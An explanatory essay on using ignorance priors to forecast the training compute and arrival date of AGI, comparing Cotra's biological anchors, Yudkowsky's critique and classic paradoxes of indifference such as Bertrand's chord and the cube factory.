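# Ignorance priors over the compute and time needed for advanced AI

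## What is an ignorance prior, and why would anyone want one for AI?

An ignorance prior is a probability distribution meant to express no information about an unknown quantity except, at most, the range in which it can lie. Philosophers and statisticians have argued over such priors for more than two centuries, mostly using dice, urns and physical constants as examples. Forecasters of artificial intelligence met the same problem when they tried to estimate when AGI would arrive, meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Many of them began by guessing how much computation it would take to train such a system, and the best-known guesses were based on the human brain or the evolution that produced it. An ignorance prior offers a different starting point for someone who thinks biology has no bearing on the question but still wants to estimate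 a date.

### Priors and even spreads

A prior is a probability distribution that someone holds before taking a given body of evidence into account. For example, someone who knows only that a die has six faces will probably give each face a probability of 1/6. This follows from the principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probability if there is no reason to favor any of them. If the die then shows forty sixes in a hundred rolls, that person will change their distribution, and the new one will be their prior for the next hundred rolls.

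Suppose all anyone knows about a task is that it takes between 1 and 1,000 seconds. Duration is continuous, so the prior is a density, a curve whose height is the probability per second. The area under the curve between two durations is the probability that the true one lies between them. A uniform prior gives equal probability to intervals of equal length, so its density is flat, at 1/999 per second. The interval from 1 to 10 seconds gets 9/999 of the probability, or 0.9%, while the one from 100 to 1,000 seconds gets 90%. The median is about 500 seconds.

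A log-uniform prior gives equal probability to every order of magnitude (factor of ten). The range from 1 to 1,000 seconds spans three orders of magnitude, so each gets a third of the probability, and the median is about 32 seconds. The density at x is proportional to 1/x, so it is a thousand times higher at 1 second than at 1,000. For any range from a to b, the probability that the quantity is below a value c in that range is (c − a)/(b − a) under the uniform prior and log(c/a)/log(b/a) under the log-uniform prior. Both priors spread probability evenly over the same range, but they disagree because what counts as "even" depends on the variable used to describe the unknown.

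For AI, the unknown is usually an amount of computation, which forecasters count in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (FLOP measures the total work in a job, and FLOP per second measures speed.) Training compute is the number of operations used to adjust a model on its data. According to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*, OpenAI's GPT-2 took an estimated 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP to train and GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25, almost 10,000 times as much, or about four orders of magnitude. Such estimates are rough. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives 5 × 10^21 for GPT-2, more than double the first figure. But a factor of two is only about a third of an order of magnitude, which is small compared with the gap between the two models, and forecasters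 usually think in powers of ten.

### How a compute forecast works

The compute requirement is the amount of training compute at which AGI first becomes achievable with the methods of a stated date. The definition includes a date because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. A forecaster estimates this requirement, then projects when the largest training run anyone can pay for will reach it.

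The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) worked through the arithmetic for a case in which training AGI requires 10^33 FLOP. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so the training run would have cost about 10^16 dollars, or ten quadrillion, which is more money than anyone has. Algorithmic progress, on the assumptions he was describing, halves the number of operations needed every two to three years. The price of computation also halves roughly every two and a half years, and companies become willing to spend more on a single run. AGI arrives when the cost of the run falls to the amount that companies are willing to spend.

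Forecasters can extrapolate prices and budgets from past records, but there were no such records for the compute requirement, because it concerns a machine that nobody had built. Some forecasters therefore estimated it from biology. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) was the most elaborate attempt. Ajeya Cotra wrote it as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funded work on AI safety. Her threshold was "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which is not quite AGI as defined above. A biological anchor is an estimate of the compute requirement taken from the brain, a human lifetime of learning, or evolution. Cotra used six hypotheses and gave each a weight.

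| Hypothesis | What it takes from biology | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain running for about 32 years: 10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 | 10^27, later raised to 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network of roughly brain size, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
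| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after as much as 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons: 10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% went to the possibility that the requirement exceeds anything the six hypotheses predict.

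The neural-network rows get most of the weight, and they depend on biology less directly than the others. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform about 10^16 FLOP for each second of its experience, ten times her central figure for the brain. She then estimated how many adjustable parameters the model would have (about 3 × 10^14) and how much data it would take to set them. Training compute is then F × H × K × P^α. Here F is the model's FLOP per second of experience, H is the horizon length (how long the model must act before its trainers learn how well it did), and K × P^α is the number of such episodes needed for P parameters, with α at about 0.8. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. For the short-horizon case she gave it a log-uniform distribution from 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a median of about 32 seconds, as in the small example above. The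 biological forecast therefore already used an even spread over orders of magnitude for a quantity that biology didn't determine.

The raw lifetime figure of 10^24 and the evolution figure of 10^41 are seventeen orders of magnitude apart. With a range that wide, the forecast depends heavily on the weights, and Cotra conceded that these rested on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person. Scott Alexander reports her forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

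### The argument from 20 watts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the 1990s, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay is a dialogue in which he argues with imagined versions of earlier forecasters and of Open Philanthropy.

His central argument compares the brain's computation with its power use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will need about 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. Estimating AGI's compute needs from the brain's computation relies on the same inference, that a machine of equal ability should use about as much of a resource as a brain does. If that inference were valid, it would work for watts as well.

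Yudkowsky argues that the version with watts looks silly and the version with FLOP looks respectable because people know more about energy than about computation. They know that a brain burns food to pump ions out of its cells, that a chip switches currents through transistors, and that the two have almost nothing in common. They don't know how the brain turns operations into thought, or how the first AGI will do so. In his view, ignorance of both is no reason to expect the unknown quantities to match, or, as he puts it, "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He adds that anyone who learned the details would surely find enormous differences, as with energy, and should therefore discount the comparison now.

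Yudkowsky had a precedent in the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 put the brain at 10^13 operations per second and expected strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers would reach that speed. They reached it two years early, but strong AI had not arrived. In Cotra's framework, the forecast failed because Moravec counted only the compute needed to run a mind and left out the much larger amount needed to train one. Yudkowsky thought this correction missed the real problem. He argued that AGI arrives when the available hardware, which rises, meets the required hardware, which falls as knowledge grows, and that biology doesn't show how much hardware is required at a given time or how fast that amount falls. Even a forecaster in 1999, he wrote, should have treated Moravec's estimate as almost entirely irrelevant, and the correct answer then was "I don't know."

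The argument is strong against using the anchors as central estimates, but weaker against using compute as the measure. A decade of research has found that more training compute and more data regularly yield better models, whereas nobody has found that using more power makes a computer more capable unless it also performs more operations. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, commented under the essay that a forecast built on inputs should give compute the most prominence, because compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour applied to AI had grown by only a few. This supports stating the requirement in FLOP, but not the claim that the number of FLOP should resemble a brain's or evolution's.

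One can therefore accept Yudkowsky's objection and change only the prior in Cotra's method. The forecaster still projects the size of the largest training run and looks for the date at which it meets the requirement, but replaces Cotra's mixture of biological estimates with an ignorance prior, which spreads belief evenly over every requirement that seems possible. This is attractive because it seems to require no assumptions about how brains or machines compute, yet it still produces a date. Yudkowsky did not take this step. He allowed that someone who must act will end up with probabilities of some sort, but he advised against expecting them to be any good.

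### The standard example

Round numbers make it easier to see what such priors imply. Suppose that the compute requirement lies somewhere between 10^27 and 10^41 FLOP, a range of fourteen orders of magnitude, and that the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026 and grows fivefold every year. After t years, the largest run uses 10^27 × 5^t FLOP. It therefore reaches a requirement of R FLOP after (log₁₀ R − 27)/0.7 years, because a factor of five is about 0.7 of an order of magnitude. If R is 10^34, the midpoint of the range on a log scale, that takes ten years.

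This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes methods stay as they were at the end of 2026, so it leaves out the algorithmic progress that would lower the requirement. Its numbers do have some basis, though.

The starting point is close to the largest published estimates. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a database of training runs, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers do not disclose the figures for their closed 2026 models, but an outside estimate in Internazionale puts GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, at almost 10^27 FLOP. That order of magnitude is believable because OpenAI told reporters that Astra's training run was its largest so far and used more than 100,000 processors, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the true starting figure were half as large, every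 date in the example would be about five months later.

Setting the bottom of the range at the same 10^27 assumes that no run so far has been enough. Not everyone agrees. At the launch of Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left it to users to judge whether this model qualified. The top of the range is Cotra's evolution anchor, so a prior designed to do without biology still has an upper limit based on it.

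The growth rate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, version of 5 November), which estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. At fivefold growth, the largest training run would cross the whole range in twenty years. It would take about 23 years at fourfold growth and 18 at sixfold.

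Compute use at individual companies does not grow this smoothly. OpenAI's earlier GPT models each used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of initial training in 2025 to continue that pattern, but it used less, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes. The industry-wide trend may also change. About a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI notes that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers compensate with more chips. Money is a harder limit. The cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and twenty more years of that would multiply the price of the largest run more than seventy billion times. No economy could pay that, so the later years of the example only illustrate the arithmetic.

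## Why does an even spread give different answers for different variables?

Spreading probability evenly over the same range can give different answers depending on which variable is used. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand discussed this problem in his 1889 textbook *Calcul des probabilités*, and his best-known example concerns a line drawn across a circle.

### Bertrand's chord

Bertrand considered an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. He asked how likely a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle. He found three answers, each by spreading probability evenly.

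Suppose the circle has a radius of 1. Each side of the triangle then has length √3 and lies 1/2 from the centre. A chord at distance d from the centre has length 2√(1 − d²), so it is longer than a side exactly when d is less than 1/2.

One way to pick a chord is to pick its two ends, with every point on the circle equally likely. If we turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end, its corners divide the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side only if its second end falls on the arc opposite the first, so the probability is 1/3.

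We could instead pick a direction for the chord and then its distance from the centre, with every distance from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chord's length depends only on the distance. Half of the possible distances are below 1/2, so the probability is 1/2.

We can also pick the chord by its midpoint, since every point inside the circle except the centre is the midpoint of exactly one chord. The chord is longer than a side if its midpoint lies in the inner circle of radius 1/2, which has an area of π/4, compared with π for the whole circle. If the midpoint is spread evenly over the circle's area, the chord has a 1/4 probability of being longer than a side.

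These calculations disagree because they weight the chord's possible distances from the centre differently. Picking the distance d directly gives a flat density. Picking a midpoint gives a density of 2d, because a thin ring has more area the farther out it lies. Picking two ends gives 2/(π√(1 − d²)), which also rises toward the edge. Someone who doesn't know how the chord was drawn can't tell which density is right.

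There are more than three answers. D'Agostini (2015), in *Bertrand 'paradox' reloaded*, notes that someone used to working with a ruler and compass might open the compass to a random width and mark off a chord of that length. If every length up to the diameter is equally likely, the chord has about a 13% chance of being longer than a side of the triangle. Any answer from 0 to 1 is possible. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox*, get an answer of p by giving probability p to the chords that pass within half a radius of the centre and 1 − p to the rest, with an even spread inside each group.

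Bertrand's own verdict was that none of his three answers was false and none was exact, because the question was badly posed.

### The cube factory

In 1989, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen devised an example that needs less geometry. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long, and nobody knows anything else about them. How likely is the next cube to have a side shorter than half a foot?

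If every side length from 0 to 1 foot is equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. But one could also describe the cubes by the area of a face, which lies between 0 and 1 square foot. A half-foot cube has a face of 1/4 of a square foot, so if every area is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. The same cube has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic foot, so an even spread over volumes from 0 to 1 cubic foot gives 1/8. Higher powers of the side length give lower probabilities, and the tenth power gives less than 0.1%.

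All of these answers concern the same cubes. A cube has a side below half a foot exactly when its volume is below an eighth of a cubic foot, so nobody can consistently give the first description a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. Yet the principle of indifference seems to require both. There is no reason to favor the shorter half of the side lengths over the longer half, so each should get 1/2. There is also no reason to favor any of eight equal intervals of volume, so each should get 1/8.

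### The change-of-variable formula

A general formula shows when two even spreads will disagree. Let X be the variable that someone has spread probability over, such as side length, and let Y be another description of the same thing, such as volume. Suppose that Y rises whenever X rises. Then Y is below some value y exactly when X is below the matching value x, so

P(Y ≤ y) = P(X ≤ x).

A density is the rate at which this cumulative probability grows. Differentiating both sides with respect to y gives

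p_Y(y) = p_X(x) · |dx/dy|.

If Y falls when X rises, then P(Y ≤ y) equals P(X ≥ x) rather than P(X ≤ x), and the derivative changes sign. The absolute value corrects for this, since a density can't be negative.

The factor |dx/dy| is the number of units of x that correspond to one unit of y at a given point. For the cubes, x is the side and y is the volume, so x = y^(1/3) and dx/dy = (1/3)y^(−2/3). A flat density of 1 over side lengths therefore becomes a density of (1/3)y^(−2/3) over volumes, which is 4/3 at a volume of 1/8 and 1/3 at a volume of 1. Someone who treats all side lengths as equally likely therefore has to treat volumes near 1/8 of a cubic foot as four times as likely as volumes near 1 cubic foot.

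If p_X is flat, p_Y can be flat only if |dx/dy| is the same everywhere, which requires a linear relationship, x = a + by, with a and b constant. Squares, roots and logarithms are not linear, so a spread that is even over a variable is uneven over its square, root or logarithm. D'Agostini put it more bluntly in an earlier primer, *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* (1995): "What is uniform in one variable is not uniform in the others!" Changing units is linear, however, so an even spread over FLOP is also even over petaFLOP (units of 10^15 FLOP). Counting years from 2026 instead of from the year 0 is linear as well.

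For compute, the most important change of variable is the logarithm. Let R be the compute requirement in FLOP and let u = log₁₀ R, so that u rises by 1 with each order of magnitude. Then R = 10^u, and dR/du is proportional to 10^u. If the density over FLOP is flat, the density over u rises tenfold with each order of magnitude, and the last order of magnitude in the range gets about 90% of the probability. The same formula turns an even spread over orders of magnitude into a density over FLOP proportional to 1/R, which is the log-uniform prior.

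### Six priors for the standard example

In the standard example, the requirement R lies between 10^27 and 10^41 FLOP, and ten years of growth increases the largest training run by seven orders of magnitude, to about 10^34 FLOP at the end of 2036. The probability that the requirement has been met by then is the probability that R is at most 10^34 FLOP, and it depends on which variable gets the even spread.

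A prior that is uniform in FLOP from 10^27 to 10^41 gives the interval from 10^27 to 10^34 a probability of (10^34 − 10^27)/(10^41 − 10^27), or about 1 in 10 million.

**Uniform in model parameters.** Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of adjustable parameters times the amount of data, so if developers increase both at the same rate, compute grows as the square of the number of parameters. Fourteen orders of magnitude of compute then correspond to seven of parameters, and ten years of growth covers 3.5 of those seven. The probability is about 10^3.5/10^7, or 0.03%.

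Bertrand gave a simpler example with the same structure, which Futility Closet's *Bertrand's Paradox* (2017) reprints in translation. A number picked at random between 0 and 100 seems to have a 1/2 chance of being above 50. Its square lies between 0 and 10,000, so the square seems to have a 3/4 chance of being above 2,500, even though this happens exactly when the number is above 50.

The result also depends on how compute grows with parameters. If data grows only as the 0.8 power of the parameters, as Cotra assumed, and the model's operations per second grow in proportion to its parameters, then compute grows as the 1.8 power of the parameters and the probability falls from 0.03% to 0.013%.

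A prior that is uniform in years over the next century ignores compute and gives each year the same probability of being when advanced AI arrives. Any ten-year period in that century therefore gets a probability of 10%.

**Log-uniform in FLOP.** The largest run has passed seven of the fourteen orders of magnitude, so the probability is 50%.

**Uniform in the logarithm of the exponent.** The exponent of R runs from 27 to 41. Someone who is unsure of the exponent in the same way that others are unsure of R might spread belief evenly over the exponent's logarithm. The probability that the exponent is below 34 is then log(34/27)/log(41/27), or about 55%.

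Let g be the number of orders of magnitude between today's largest run and the requirement. Someone who has no idea whether g is closer to 1 or to 10 might use a prior that is **log-uniform in g**, which gives equal probability to equal ratios of g. Under this prior, g is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 5 and 10. If g ranges from 1 to 14, the probability that it is at most 7 is log 7/log 14, or about 74%.

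| Variable that gets an even spread | Range | Calculation | Probability that the requirement is met by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 10^27 to 10^41 | (10^34 − 10^27)/(10^41 − 10^27) | 0.00001% (1 in 10 million) |
| Model parameters, with compute growing as their square | Seven orders of magnitude | (10^3.5 − 1)/(10^7 − 1) | 0.03% |
| Years | 0 to 100 | 10/100 | 10% |
| Logarithm of FLOP | 27 to 41 | (34 − 27)/(41 − 27) | 50% |
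| Logarithm of the exponent | log 27 to log 41 | log(34/27)/log(41/27) | 55% |
| Logarithm of the orders of magnitude still to go | log 1 to log 14 | log 7/log 14 | 74% |

Two of these rows differ from the others in range as well as variable. The last row can't start at zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It starts at one order of magnitude instead, which rules out a requirement between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP. That choice is arbitrary, and starting at a tenth of an order of magnitude would raise the probability from 74% to 86%.

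The row for years differs from the log-uniform row only because it covers a longer period. When compute grows at a constant rate, the number of years until a requirement is met is a linear function of the requirement's logarithm. Compute takes twenty years to cross the range of fourteen orders of magnitude, so an even spread over those years is the same prior as an even spread over the orders of magnitude, and both give 50%. Extending the period to a century lowers this to 10%. At fivefold growth per year, a century is equivalent to allowing requirements of up to about 10^97 FLOP.

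The other differences come from the choice of variable, and there are many more variables to choose from. Suppose someone spreads belief evenly over R^a, where a is any number except zero. The probability that R is at most 10^34 is then

(10^(34a) − 10^(27a))/(10^(41a) − 10^(27a)) = 1/(1 + 10^(7a)).

With a = 1 this is the uniform prior over FLOP, and with a = 1/2 it is the uniform prior over parameters. As a approaches zero, the probability that the requirement is met by 2036 approaches 50%, the log-uniform answer. If a is negative, the probability is above 50%. With a = −1, the prior is uniform over the number of AGIs that could be trained with 10^41 FLOP, which is between 1 and 10^14. That number is almost certain to be more than 10^7, which means that one AGI needs less than 10^34 FLOP. The probability that the requirement is met by 2036 is then about 99.99999%.

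### Why the choice of variable is a claim about AI

Having no information therefore doesn't determine a probability until someone chooses which variable to spread it evenly over. The choice matters because adopting any of these priors means accepting definite beliefs about AI. Those beliefs are easier to see when all the priors are expressed in the same terms.

The uniform prior over FLOP gives a 90% probability that AGI requires between 10^40 and 10^41 FLOP, the highest order of magnitude in the range. Someone who holds that prior should be willing to bet at nine to one that training AGI will take more than a tenth of the compute in Cotra's evolution anchor, and hardly anyone would call that ignorance. The prior over parameters gives the same interval 68%, the log-uniform prior gives it 7%, and the prior over orders of magnitude still to go gives it less than 3%. Evidence about how AI systems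 learn could count for or against each of these figures.

Defenders of the principle of indifference have a standard reply to the charge that it turns ignorance into information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they say the principle only sets out how to manage ignorance, since any unequal assignment would express knowledge that the person doesn't have. This is persuasive when the possibilities are already separate. If a prize is behind one of three doors, it would be odd to give any door a probability other than 1/3. With a continuous quantity, though, every prior in the table is even over one variable and uneven over the others, and the reply gives no reason to choose one variable over another.

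Dividing the range into separate possibilities doesn't solve this. A forecaster could give each of the fourteen orders of magnitude a probability of 1/14, which produces the log-uniform prior. But another forecaster could divide the same range into fourteen intervals with equal numbers of FLOP and give each of those 1/14. The first interval would run from 10^27 to about 7 × 10^39 FLOP, covering almost thirteen orders of magnitude. The philosopher Terrence Fine objected more generally in 1973 that someone who is truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, but the principle of indifference gives different probabilities depending on which of these it is applied to.

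In *The Principles of Probability* (2025), the mathematician Jason Swanson reaches a similar conclusion by defining indifference precisely as a symmetry condition. If swapping some of the names in a problem leaves everything known about it unchanged, the swap must also leave the probabilities unchanged. For Bertrand's chord, this requires only that turning the circle makes no difference, which is compatible with any answer from 0 to 1. For a number c known only to lie between 0 and 1, the condition has no effect on the probabilities.

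Adding a second quantity to the problem can change the probabilities that even-handedness requires for the first. If one defines d as 1 − c and treats the two names as interchangeable, c has to be as likely to lie below 1/2 as above it. Swanson also gives a different definition of d that moves this dividing point to 1/3. He explains that the new name changes the question, because the problem now contains two numbers and no longer identifies which was the original. Similarly, a forecaster who describes the requirement in parameters instead of FLOP gains no evidence about AI, but adds an assumption by choosing to spread probability evenly over parameters.

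### Can a defender dismiss the odd variables?

One reply is that some of these variables are contrived. People don't naturally think about the logarithm of an exponent, so it might be reasonable to ignore it and keep only the variables that experts use.

A good argument against that variable is that its answer depends on the unit. Counting in petaFLOP instead of FLOP changes the range of exponents from 27–41 to 12–26 and raises the probability from 55% to 59%. The choice of unit has no bearing on AI, so it shouldn't affect a forecast. But the other five priors don't depend on the unit, as long as the limits of the range are converted with it, and their probabilities still range from 1 in 10 million to 74%.

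The other variables are harder to call unnatural. FLOP is the unit that defines the requirement. Engineers choose the number of parameters when they design a model, and Cotra estimated parameters first and calculated compute from them. Most people want to know how many years AGI will take. Training runs are usually compared in orders of magnitude, and the number remaining before AGI is a reasonable measure of how far away it is. Familiarity therefore doesn't single out one variable, and a variable may be familiar for reasons unrelated to how much compute AGI needs.

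Someone might instead reject the uniform prior over FLOP because a probability of 1 in 10 million is absurdly low. That seems right, but it relies on an existing opinion about AI. A forecaster who tries several variables and keeps the one with the most plausible result is using such an opinion to choose the prior. This can be a sensible way to forecast, but the result is no longer an ignorance prior.

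A defender therefore needs a reason to prefer one variable, and that reason can't depend on liking the date it produces. In Bertrand's problem, people usually look for such a reason in the process that produces the chord. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi treat his three answers as conditional probabilities, each correct for a particular way of tossing a stick onto a circle, and propose averaging over all possible ways of tossing it. They still have to decide first what is being tossed, because they expect a stick to give a different answer from a pair of pebbles that mark the chord's two ends. D'Agostini prefers to replace the abstract question with a practical one, such as what chord a student will draw when asked for one without warning. In his experience, unsophisticated students draw typical chords, while he expects at least one of the advanced students to draw a diameter or a tiny chord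 near the edge. Knowing who is drawing therefore gives him a reason to favor some lengths over others.

The same approach would work for the cube factory. If a customer ordered boxes of various capacities and the machines were built to match, volume would be a better variable than side length. But no known process produces compute requirements for AGI, and nobody can collect a sample of them. The methods of a given date have a single, unknown requirement. A defender could still argue for a variable based on what determines that requirement, for example by showing that it is the product of several unknown factors, but that argument would use information about AI.

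The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wants to keep the principle of indifference but accepts that it needs a further standard. In *Simplicity and indifference*, he imagines a murder that only the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed. Without further evidence, it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the gardener did it, and he thinks some principle of indifference has to explain why. He proposes giving equal probability to hypotheses that are equally simple and equally specific. But simplicity depends on the language used to state a hypothesis, so he suspects that one language must be privileged, though he doesn't know how to define it. He says it is completely unclear what his principle implies for the cube factory. Its implications for compute are no clearer, because a language that treats FLOP as basic may favor a different prior from one that treats orders of magnitude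 as basic.

The remaining option is to argue from symmetry. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that a prior should stay the same under any change that leaves the problem equivalent, which can single out one variable in some cases. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, objects that for Bertrand's chord the result still depends on how the chord is selected. For AI, a defender would have to show which changes to the compute problem leave it equivalent, and why someone who knows nothing about how much compute is needed should accept that they do. Critics who think nobody can show this often recommend using a set of priors, or no prior at all.

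## Is there a good reason to spread belief evenly over orders of magnitude?

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued in the 1930s that the log-uniform prior was the right way to express ignorance of a positive quantity, and Jaynes later derived it from a symmetry. AI forecasters have mostly defended it less formally, as a sensible first guess about a large number of unknown size.

### The argument from units

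Imagine two forecasters who have no idea how large the compute requirement is. One counts in FLOP and has a density f, and the other counts in petaFLOP and has a density g. A requirement of x FLOP is qx petaFLOP, where q = 10^−15. If the two hold the same beliefs about the world, the change-of-variable formula connects their densities:

f(x) = q · g(qx).

So far this is only a conversion between units, and it would hold whatever they believed. But if neither has any idea what sort of number to expect, they are in the same position, so they should choose the same function. Then g = f, and

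f(x) = q · f(qx).

This has to hold for every unit, and so for every positive q. Setting x = 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q. The density is therefore proportional to 1/x, which gives every order of magnitude the same weight.

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, imagined two observers whose watches run at different speeds. They watch the same random events and want to estimate the rate λ at which the events happen, but neither knows anything about the time scale. Jaynes's basic rule was that people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. Here, that rule gives a prior density for λ proportional to 1/λ. He called the set of changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one its transformation group.

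A density of 1/x over all positive numbers has an infinite total, because there are infinitely many orders of magnitude above and below any positive number. So it isn't a probability distribution, and statisticians call it an improper prior. Jaynes replied that nobody is ever that ignorant. Going from the size of an atom to the size of a galaxy would change any practical problem, so the argument applies only over the range where one has no idea of the scale. Cutting the density off at the ends of that range gives the log-uniform prior.

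Jaynes also warned that the rule doesn't apply to every quantity that can't be negative. Suppose θ is an unknown position on an endless line. Moving the origin should make no difference, so the ignorance prior over θ is flat. Now define a positive number φ by θ = φ − 1/φ. Each position corresponds to exactly one φ, but the flat prior over θ gives φ a density proportional to 1 + 1/φ², not the 1/φ that the rule would give. In his view, the rule works for a scale parameter, meaning a number that stretches or shrinks the expected measurements in proportion to itself. Being positive doesn't by itself make a compute requirement a scale parameter.

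### FLOP, parameters and dollars

Jeffreys had a different argument, which Jaynes reports. He wanted a prior that would express the same belief whether one described a quantity as σ or as some power of it, σ^m. The 1/x density does this. If y = x^m, then x = y^(1/m) and dx/dy is proportional to y^(1/m − 1), so the density over y is proportional to

y^(−1/m) · y^(1/m − 1) = 1/y.

A prior that is log-uniform in a quantity is therefore also log-uniform in its square, its root and its reciprocal.

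Spreading belief evenly over orders of magnitude gives the same answer for some of the variables in the standard example, so there is no need to decide which of them is the natural one. By the end of 2036, the largest training run will have covered half of the orders of magnitude in the range, whether we count FLOP or parameters and whatever power relates the two. The same holds for dollars at the 2020 price of compute, which turns the range into 10^10 to 10^24 dollars. The probability is 50% in each case, whereas uniform priors over FLOP and over parameters give probabilities that differ by a factor of thousands.

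Log-uniform priors don't agree under every change of variable, and Jaynes pointed out that they couldn't. Suppose developing AGI takes one successful training run plus 10^30 FLOP of experiments. A log-uniform prior over the run gives a 21% chance that it needs less than 10^30 FLOP, in which case the total is between 10^30 and 2 × 10^30. A log-uniform prior over the total, from 10^30 to 10^41, gives that interval less than 3%. The choice of variable matters again because the total adds a fixed amount to the run rather than raising it to a power. A log-uniform prior over dollars also stops matching one over FLOP once the price of compute changes, because the cost of a given amount of compute then depends on the date.

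Like the log-uniform prior, a prior spread evenly over the logarithm of the exponent keeps its form when the quantity is raised to a power. Taking a square root, for example, halves every exponent but leaves the ratios between exponents unchanged. But this second prior changes with the unit, so the case for the log-uniform prior needs both the argument from powers and the argument from units.

### A symmetry that made a correct prediction

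Jaynes's most persuasive example of this kind of reasoning was Bertrand's chord problem. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he imagined someone tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor. Bertrand hadn't said which way the observer was facing, how big the circle was or exactly where it lay. Jaynes argued that if the problem has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on any of these.

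Rotating the observer shows only that the chord's direction doesn't matter, but changing the size of the circle rules out the answer of 1/3. If a circle of radius 1 has a smaller circle inside it, and the chords of both must follow the same distribution relative to the circle's size, then the probability that a chord of the larger circle passes within distance r of its centre must be r^k for some positive k. An even spread over the chord's endpoints, which gives 1/3, doesn't have this form. The other two answers are both consistent with it, with k = 1 giving 1/2 and k = 2 giving 1/4.

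We can decide between them by moving the circle slightly to one side. A straw that crosses both the old and new circles makes a chord in each, with different midpoints. Matching sets of midpoints have the same probability in both circles only if k = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws at a five-inch circle from a standing position. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the predicted distribution very well. Jaynes attributed the fit to the tossers' lack of skill. Any other distribution would have differed between circles a small distance apart, and people who struggle to hit a circle can't aim finely enough to produce such a difference.

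Jaynes concluded that people should be indifferent between problems, not between events. Intuitions about which events are equally likely had led to Bertrand's three answers, but whether two problems are equivalent, Jaynes thought, depends only on how they are stated. A defender of the log-uniform prior for AI would like to argue similarly that the question of how much compute AGI needs doesn't mention a scale, so its answer shouldn't depend on one.

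### Where does the symmetry come from?

Philosophers have objected that Jaynes himself added the symmetry to Bertrand's problem. Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, points out that a straw is part of a line running across the whole floor, so a chord in one circle fixes the chord in any other circle that the line crosses. Jaynes's last step depends on this link, but Bertrand's question is only about a chord of one circle. In Shackel's view, Jaynes solved the problem of tossing straws but not the general problem. Drory, quoted in R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes’ principle of transformation groups* (2015), goes further and claims that all three of Bertrand's answers, and others, follow from the same three symmetries of rotation, scale and position.

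Shackel finds that spreading belief evenly over the competing priors leads to a regress, because an even spread requires a way to measure sets of priors, and there are many. The same difficulty appears on a small scale with the six priors for the standard example, because ignorance doesn't determine which priors to include. Their average probability that the requirement is met by the end of 2036 is about 32%, but adding the prior that is uniform over the number of AGIs one could train with 10^41 FLOP raises the average to 41%.

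Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, objects to the argument from units itself. Suppose one observer measures in minutes and the other in seconds. Both know that the second observer's number will be sixty times the first's, so swapping the observers does change something, and they aren't in the same state of knowledge. Norton allows that the difference may be too small to matter, but he denies that the argument is as strong as one based on a perfect symmetry.

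For comparison, he describes a problem that does have a symmetry. A glass contains water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water then lies in the same range, so swapping the words "water" and "wine" leaves the description unchanged. The two ratios must therefore have the same probability density. This rules out a flat density. It allows a density proportional to 1/x, but also any other that is symmetric about a ratio of 1 on a logarithmic scale.

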